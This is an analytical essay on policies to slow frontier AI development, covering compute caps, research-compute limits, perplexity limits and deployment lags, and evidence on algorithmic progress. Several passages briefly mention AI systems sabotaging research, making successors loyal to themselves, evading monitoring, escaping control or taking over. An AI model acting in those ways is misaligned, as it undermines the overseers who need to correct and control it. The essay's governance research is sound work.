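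Some of the savings from training a model with less compute are also lost when the model is used. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook its earlier Qwen2.5-72B within seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to run because it writes far more text for each answer.

The frontier rate is therefore the right one for judging whether a cap slows the leading companies, and it probably lies toward the lower end of the range, though nobody has measured it well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many benchmarks on one scale, estimated sixfold a year with its main method, and tenfold and twentyfold with two others. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about threefold from the falling price of getting a given benchmark score,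 but that price measures the cost of running models, and only indirectly the cost of training them.

Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress in February 2026, counting post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold, the freeze would remove 38 percent of the growth. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" for several reasons. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any moment, and a critic showed that without this assumption the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data, and some from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, could account for less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain at small scale. If the rest depends on scale, a freeze would remove part of what the table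 counts as algorithmic progress.

### How fast training runs are growing

The fourfold growth rate for compute, from the trend that Epoch AI cites, is also uncertain, and later evidence suggests it is slower. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

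This weakens the case for a cap at 10^26 FLOP, because Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models under it. It also reduces the benefit of a freeze at today's sizes. If the largest runs grow only twofold a year, a freeze removes 39 percent of the growth at threefold algorithmic progress and 23 percent at tenfold. Total compute is still growing quickly, and Anthropic's spending on it is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a limit on a company's total compute would remove more growth than a limit on single runs.

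OpenAI's own record comes close to a test. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Improvement then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity, the form in which OpenAI reports loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

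One explanation favours the defenders. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute at about the same time. On this account, a company with a strong incentive to find better methods could not improve its pretraining much while its runs stayed the same size. gw calls this a hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes puts more weight on gains in compute efficiency. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

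OpenAI's products kept improving over the same period, which is another problem for defenders of a cap. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general capability scale, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica notes that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A cap that didn't count reinforcement learning would have missed that part of the improvement.

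### How the effect shrinks

Even on the defenders' own figures, a freeze would slow development without stopping it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, companies would still make a year's worth of progress every 27 months. A capability that now needs ten times the permitted compute would fit under the cap in about two years at that rate, or in about nine months if efficiency rose twentyfold each year. Barnett, who favours caps, accepts that governments would probably also need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Barnett expects compute limits to stop working entirely if algorithms improved until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

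AI systems that do AI research could bring that point closer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than Davidson had expected. Davidson thinks the most important question is whether this feedback can keep accelerating while compute stays fixed. Companies would automate their research with or without a cap, so automation alone would reduce the cap's effect but not cancel it. If methods improved a hundredfold a year and training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold, a freeze would remove 23 percent of the growth. If methods improved a thousandfold, it would remove 17 percent, and companies would need a little over 14 months to make the progress they would otherwise have made in a year.

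## The case for limiting research as well as training

A third group agrees with the critics that a company barred from larger training runs would put more effort into improving its methods, and with the defenders that limits on compute can slow AI development. Its members conclude that a limit has to cover research too. A freeze on training runs affects only g_C, the yearly growth in compute, whereas a limit on research also affects g_A, the yearly gain from better methods.

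Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, shares the critics' worry that unused improvements would pile up while large runs are delayed, and adds that foreign rivals could steal them. Lifland therefore expects a limit to work much better if it also slows the research.

The simplest way to slow research is to restrict its compute, but this works only if research needs a lot of it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete. The result follows largely from that assumption about experiment compute, which rules out AI systems that speed up their own improvement without extra chips.

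Recent work on Anthropic gives some independent support. METR estimated that the company's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that researchers with AI assistance have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The calculation uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

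software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, halving research compute while labour stays the same would slow software progress by 27 percent, well short of half. Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula, and takes that conclusion as a reason to restrict research compute.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The strictest design is an international agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025. Barnett describes it as having five main parts.

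1. States prohibit training runs above a compute ceiling.
2. They move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres.
3. Monitoring mechanisms on the hardware check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training.
4. States restrict research that would undermine the ceiling. This covers research into general-purpose AI capabilities and into distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many separate clusters.
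5. Each state enforces the rules at home and lets its rivals verify that it does.

The research restrictions are meant to protect the compute ceiling. As better methods force regulators to lower the ceiling, much smaller clusters can do the prohibited training, so inspectors have to find and watch many more of them. Progress in distributed training would cause a similar problem, because a developer could combine many clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic of a distributed run. These steps would make the regime more intrusive, and a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

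Under the agreement, companies could still run their existing models, for customers or for themselves. They could also train models with small compute budgets, and possibly larger ones in narrow, safe fields. Barnett wants the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so that the public keeps the benefits of AI that poses no catastrophic danger.

The weakest point of the design in late 2026 is that it lets people keep running existing models. Barnett would allow this because today's models are not catastrophically dangerous, but the definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to develop harmful ones. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, some current models may be close to meeting that definition. Governments would then have to monitor inference as well, including on small clusters, which Barnett considers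 prohibitively difficult. They would also have to act early, since nobody can take back a method once others know it, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### A 15 percent cap on capabilities research

The AI Futures Project has looked for limits that one government could impose at home. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving their models. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from their safety research. Auditors would not need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would have to share almost all of that work with its rivals.

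In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a single limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which would shift compute away from capabilities research. Their main estimate assumes a cap of 15 percent starting in January 2027. Each company would log what its chips are doing, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares, which an outside auditor would check. Larsen and Dean give example figures for a company before and after a cut to about 20 percent. The figures in each column add up to slightly less than 100 percent.

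| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly. It includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that helps with these tasks. A project that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. They concede that they can't give a crisp definition, but they think this matters little as long as no company can use compute outside the category to make its models much more capable.

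The cap closes the main gap in a training ceiling. Experiments and reinforcement learning count against the same 15 percent as the final run, so a company can't respond by moving compute to them. The company could still hire as many researchers as it likes and choose which experiments to run. Managers would presumably cancel the least promising ones first, so a company that lost three-quarters of its research compute would lose less than three-quarters of its useful results. It could also move its chips back to research as soon as the cap ended.

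This cap, like any cap on a share, also lets research compute grow with the company's total, and the chips moved to customers would earn revenue to buy more. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limits that avoid this problem. One of them fixes research compute at 10 percent of what the company's total compute is at the end of 2026. That would cut the example company's research compute 6.4-fold, and later growth could not undo the cut.

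Others want a limit that regulators can adjust. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody can know in advance when a slowdown will be most valuable, so an absolute pause could easily come too early. A premature pause would stop development when safety work is not especially productive and keep people from learning when the critical period is. felipecalerof prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or variable-rate taxes.

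### Where a one-year delay could come from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15 percent cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. By this they mean a period in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting research from 64 percent to 15 percent of a company's compute reduces research compute 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as OpenAI's did up to the end of 2025, research compute returns to its old level after 12.6 months. The company stays about a year behind where it would have been, because its research compute would also have kept growing without the cap. If total compute grows only threefold a year, the recovery takes almost 16 months.

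This arithmetic assumes capability depends on research compute alone. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 4.3-fold cut would reduce software progress only 1.9-fold if the company's researchers stayed as productive, and the delay would be shorter. But the AI agents that do part of the research run on the same capped compute, so the company would also lose labour. If all the labour came from AI agents and fell in proportion, software progress would also fall 4.3-fold.

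A simulation with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model takes more of this into account. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* reports that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the period of rapid AI progress about six times longer (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8). Research compute here covers experiments, AI agents doing research and the final training runs.

The simulation treats AI development as one continuous training run. Capability grows at a rate that depends on the hardware in use and the efficiency of the software. Software efficiency grows with research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. When research compute falls, capability at first grows more slowly by the full size of the cut. Software keeps improving, though, and the growth of capability recovers until the two are growing at the same rate. The slowdown then settles at:

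slowdown = c^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

Here c is the size of the cut, λ measures how strongly research effort depends on compute, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The slowdown approaches the full size of the cut when β is large, and equals the loss of research effort alone when β is near zero.

A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78. With the same exponent, a 4.3-fold cut gives a slowdown of about 3.1-fold, or 2.2 to 3.7 across the interval. A six-month transition would then take about 19 months, again a delay of roughly a year. A three-month transition would be delayed by about six months. The simulation holds compute constant after the cut, so a cap on a growing company's share would slow the transition less.

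These two calculations are illustrations, not Larsen and Dean's own derivation, but they show that a one-year estimate has to assume that research depends heavily on compute and that the transition is long enough for a threefold slowdown to add substantial time. The delay also depends on when the restrictions start. One reader used a similar model to estimate the effect of removing 90 percent of the leading company's compute and attacking the chip supply chain. In that model, superintelligence arrived about 7.5 years later when the loss came early, but only about six months later when it came just before the company finished training.

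Larsen and Dean published their proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable regime, such as the MIRI agreement. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) add that their basic auditing method would need further measures to be robust enough to verify a slowdown.

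An economist's model casts doubt on taking compute for safety research from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where a company should find this extra compute if a regulator limits both how much service customers lose and how long each new capability is delayed. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models.

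Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, provides nearly all the benefit. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, this lowers it to 51 percent, and if it is 25 percent, to 14 percent. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point in both cases. The AI Futures Project would move compute in nearly the opposite direction, from research to customers.

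However, the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only up to a deadline, so the result is weak evidence about long delays, which MIRI wants and which Larsen and Dean hope their year would lead to. The result is more troubling for a moderate cap. If the cap produces only a short delay, the amount of safety research done in that time may matter more than the delay itself.

### A limit on how well models predict text

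*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the idea that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in the text, where a token is a word or part of a word and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

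Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If the logarithms are natural, a model at that level gives the right token a probability of about one half, as a geometric average. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

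A limit of this kind slows research only indirectly. Unlike a compute ceiling, it stops a company from using better methods and data to build a better base model (the model that pretraining produces), whether or not the run uses more compute. But the company may still buy chips, hire researchers, run experiments on small models and discover methods it can't yet use. It may also continue reinforcement learning and inference, as long as it starts from a permitted base model.

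The first practical difficulty is comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln p of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.70 and the second 0.50, so only the second breaches a limit of 0.68. Regulators could avoid this distortion by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble the shared texts fairly easily.

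Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit based on perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, and some changes would be hard to classify as cheating or legitimate. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

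Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, published on 4 December 2026, argues against relying on pretraining loss alone. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's general capability scale, 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

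Kaplan's third reason is the expected shift to reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which models practise, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Critics of partial limits usually complain that the work left unrestricted is harder to see, but Kaplan argues that some of it is also more dangerous.

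Kaplan would track three other things: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Any such measure would make a difference only if regulators applied it before release. Both companies' published curves include models that customers can't use, and according to 机器之心, the newest of these from Anthropic, dated November 2026, scores well above the company's best released model.

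Larsen and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be a serious gap too. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, and such a system could probably build smarter successors despite the limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal because it would slow development and could establish a standard that later rules improve. They would support it much more strongly if it also limited the accumulation of unused methods.

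### Keeping the newest models out of research

The last design restricts which AI systems a company may use for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting on LessWrong as elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions. A lag allows only models of at least a certain age, while a freeze bars any model above a fixed level of capability.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of about nine months in their August proposals. If such a rule took effect in January 2027, researchers could use only models that had finished training by April 2026. In October 2027, they could start using models that finished training in January 2027. Their AI assistants would keep improving, but nine months behind the company's best models. If the rule instead froze which models they could use, their assistants would stay the same while the company's best models moved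 further ahead. Westover would accept either a six-month lag or a ban on using models made after January 2026.

Much shorter waits would serve a different purpose, giving testers time to find problems before a model begins work on its successor. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before a company may use a new version of a model internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would start on the date the company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Ten days would hardly slow research. annawang would let the company keep training during the wait, partly because a ban would cause unused methods to build up and partly because it would lead companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

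None of these rules limits experiments, training runs or the number of human researchers. A company may train as many strong models as it likes, sell them to customers, and use them for research as soon as the restriction ends. A rule that covered only a company's own models might also fail if the company could use a rival's newest one. Lifland and Dean therefore distinguish lags that apply only inside the company from lags that also cover outside use.

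Lifland and colleagues point out that a lag delays the moment when AI systems are capable enough to sabotage research, or to make the next model loyal to themselves instead of to people. A compute cap lacks this benefit, because a company could still use its newest and least understood model for that research, only with fewer chips.

### Research caps or deployment lags

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers blocking the internal use of models to moving compute away from research. His argument mainly concerns a regime in which risk assessments decide when a company must slow down. Lifland and Dean, writing partly in response, compare the two policies outside such a regime and conclude that compute caps are about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. They describe their post as rougher than usual and say they may well change their minds.

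They say a compute cap brings an immediate slowdown, while a lag or freeze brings long-term and structural benefits. AI's growing role in research may explain part of the difference. While people still do much of the research, going back to last year's models slows a company relatively little, but losing three-quarters of its research compute hurts immediately. As AI takes over more of the research, the age of the permitted models matters more, so a lag or freeze tightens in a way that a cap on the share of compute does not.

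Lifland disputes that a lag would be easier to enforce than a compute cap, even though nobody would have to divide a company's work into capabilities research and everything else. To verify a lag, auditors would have to know that none of the company's chips were running a newer model for research, and that no supposed customer was doing research and passing it back. They would need much the same records as for a compute cap, including a reliable account of all the company's chips.

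The disagreement is also about how far to trust risk assessments. Under one popular approach, a company must present a safety case, an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape control, before using the model. If outside auditors aren't convinced, development stops. In principle, such a rule could slow a company only when a particular model is dangerous.

Westover argues that relying on risk assessment can't work yet, since nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to use ad hoc judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, and would probably let dangerous ones through. Stopping a dangerous model before use would also do nothing about a rival that stole the methods behind it. Westover accepts that risk assessment should help decide how fast AI develops, but wants limits in place before the science of it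 matures.

Politics aside, Lifland and Dean would combine a compute cap with a lag or freeze. They consider the two close enough that, if governments or companies were much more willing to accept one, its supporters should push for it.

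## Whether better algorithms can make up for missing compute

How long a cap would delay AI depends on how well research effort can substitute for compute. A cap will slow researchers only a little if they can manage with fewer experiments, but a cap that covers research will slow them a lot if they soon run out of useful work without experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how much a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If researchers become 10 percent more expensive compared with chips, the number of chips the company uses per researcher rises by about 20 percent if σ is 2, but by only about 5 percent if σ is 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, a company needs the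 inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

With K for research compute and L for research labour, the usual formula is:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the Cobb-Douglas form. Greenblatt's formula for software progress, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, has this form. Under it, if a company loses four-fifths of its research compute but keeps all its researchers, its progress slows by a factor of 5^0.45, or about 2.1.

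The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are modelling assumptions, and so is the choice of σ = 1. The table keeps the weights at 0.45 and 0.55 for the company's present mix of inputs and changes only σ. The σ value of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu's study of company spending.

| σ | Research with a fifth of the compute | Labour needed to restore the old speed | Research with 100 times the labour and the same compute |
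|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.7 times slower | 2 times as much | 41 times faster |
| 1 | 2.1 times slower | 3.7 times as much | 13 times faster |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times slower | No amount is enough | 2.2 times faster |
| 0 | 5 times slower | No amount is enough | No faster |

The rows differ little for a moderate cut in compute, but they differ enormously once labour becomes plentiful, as it would if AI models could do most of the research. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would leave research at 44 percent of its old speed after a fivefold cut in compute.

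The AI Futures Project's simulation implies that progress scales with compute to the power of about 0.78. A fivefold cut in compute would therefore slow progress about 3.5-fold, partly because the company would lose AI labour as well as experiments.

A freeze that covers only training runs would leave research compute untouched. But if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, research would have to go about 2.3 times as fast to make up for the lost growth in training compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would take more than four times as much labour alone, six times as much research compute alone, or 2.3 times as much of both. Cancelling a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP would free too few chips to supply that compute, so most of the increase would have to come from labour. The outcome would therefore depend on whether AI can do the work of researchers.

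### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett tried to estimate how much compute research needs from how much past researchers had used. Barnett read the published descriptions of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models they build on, and listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers had adopted. For each one, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations the researchers had used to train models, and noted how fast their hardware was.

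Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in three and a half hours.

Other improvements took many chips but hardly any operations. ZeRO, for example, is a way to divide a model's memory among many chips. It doesn't change what the model computes, so its developers didn't have to train a whole model to check the quality of the result, but they needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. A cap on chips might prevent such work even though a cap on operations would hardly affect it.

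About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. This conclusion deserves some extra weight because Barnett supports compute limits and would presumably have preferred a different answer.

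The compute used to develop an innovation is growing, however. Among innovations that used a meaningful number of operations, that number rose 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. Chips became cheaper much more slowly, so researchers were choosing to spend more. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett expects that caps at that level might slow progress, but they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute of 2025's frontier runs. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on single runs would not affect the median innovation until about 2033.

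Barnett's count leaves out much of the compute that research uses. Papers seldom describe failed experiments. The first paper on a method may test it on small models, while a company that wants to use the method will first check it on much larger ones, which takes far more compute. Each innovation also depends on earlier work that Barnett didn't include in that innovation's total. The count excludes closed models and post-training.

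Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap they would do smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and run their chips for longer. They might also choose different problems and look for methods that suit small models.

How companies use their compute suggests that the uncounted compute needs are large. Larsen and Dean's example company puts 64 percent of its compute into capabilities research, including training. If eight chips were enough for half of the useful ideas, the company could sell most of that compute to customers. One possible reason it doesn't is that small experiments produce many candidates, and finding the few that help a frontier model takes far more compute. Another is that extra experiments bring small gains that are still worth a lot of money to a company in a race. A research-compute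 cap would hurt badly in the first case but much less than its size suggests in the second.

The count also weights all innovations equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Research that uses little compute can produce the most valuable results. The transformer took less compute to develop than most innovations on the list, and Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 models, attribute nearly a fifth of the improvement in language modelling since 2015 to it.

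### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method can take little compute to discover and still need a large model to be useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, distinguishes compute-independent methods, which help about equally at every model size, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models a great deal but help small models little or even harm them.

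Sanderson and colleagues measure a method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute a model needs without the method divided by the compute an equally good model needs with it. For English-to-French translation, the best system before the transformer took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23. A comparison between larger systems gave a gain of about 50. But older designs can beat the transformer in very small models, so they class it as compute-dependent. They also class mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent. These models use only a few of their specialised parts for each word, for a gain of about 7. Their examples of compute-independent methods include FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central step of the transformer.

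Sanderson and colleagues then tested the distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent methods by training small language models of two sizes with nanoGPT, a simple open-source training program. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5 at both sizes. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and matched the baseline in the larger one. They conclude that limits on hardware can't prevent all progress.

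A training cap would withhold only those methods that begin to help above the cap. The transformer's advantage showed in training runs of 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models gain most above about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP cap. Companies under such a cap could therefore use every method that Sanderson and colleagues discuss. Nobody knows how many methods begin to help only above the cap. Researchers might never notice one, because it would look useless in every experiment they could run.

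The small models in the test are also a weak guide to frontier training. The large gains that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain at small scale are stronger evidence that scale matters.

### What companies' spending shows about substitution

Instead of counting innovations, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what companies bought. If a company is trying to do research at the lowest cost, its choices should follow this equation, in which w is the price of labour and r the price of compute:

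ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more strongly companies responded by using more compute per researcher, the higher σ must be. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. That value would make research labour and compute strong substitutes.

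Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that improving a frontier model requires experiments near its size, which need more compute as frontier models grow. It therefore replaces research compute, measured in operations, with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. That number is the company's research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments near-perfect complements.

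The two results differ because the first uses the price of an operation, which fell, and the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. Companies used more compute per researcher in both accounts, in the first because compute was cheap and in the second because they could not do without it, even at a higher price.

The data can't show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses slightly better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have made no difference, and it made a very large one.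 Headcounts included sales and office staff, and many wage figures came from job postings and salary websites.

Complementarity normally strengthens the case for caps, but the second model implies that freezing only the size of training runs would speed up research where experiments are the bottleneck. If the largest permitted run stops growing, the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment stops growing too. A company whose total compute still triples each year could then run three times as many of these experiments as the year before. Whitfill and Wu don't discuss caps, and a frontier frozen by law may differ from one that companies have reached by choice, but under their second model a cap on research compute would work far better than a cap on training compute.

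### A forecast that depends on compute alone

Whitfill also wrote *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* with Snodin and Becker. It derives in three steps that the growth of time horizons slows as much as the growth of compute.

First, the length of the tasks that AI can complete depends on effective compute. Second, better methods come from experiment compute alone:

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

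Here A is the gain from better algorithms, E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Third, training and experiment compute grow together, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of total research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step, the link between training compute and capability, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models in a family use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon, shared by both families and all the benchmarks, explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, and 95 percent after a correction for undersized training data. This supports the first step but doesn't test the second, on which critics and defenders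 disagree.

The forecast is still useful for showing what would happen if compute were the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues fed in OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows gradually from about 2028, without any freeze. This slowdown delays AI that can complete a month-long task half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

An appendix adds human researchers to the second step, and the effect depends on what happens to labour. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year, methods had been improving 3.5-fold, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and research labour had been growing as fast as compute. Under Greenblatt's weights, halving the growth rate of compute while labour keeps its old pace would reduce the growth of time horizons to 63 percent of its former rate instead of 50 percent. If labour slows along with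 compute, as it would if AI agents supplied it and ran on the same limited chips, the figure returns to 50 percent.

### When AI does the research

Almost all of this evidence comes from a time when people did the research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI had contributed no research labour before 2025. The most detailed study of what has happened since is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on several points.

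Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

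*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR's figure of 80 percent for AI's share is tentative, and it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but it also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The benchmarks contain mostly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on many of the benchmarks.

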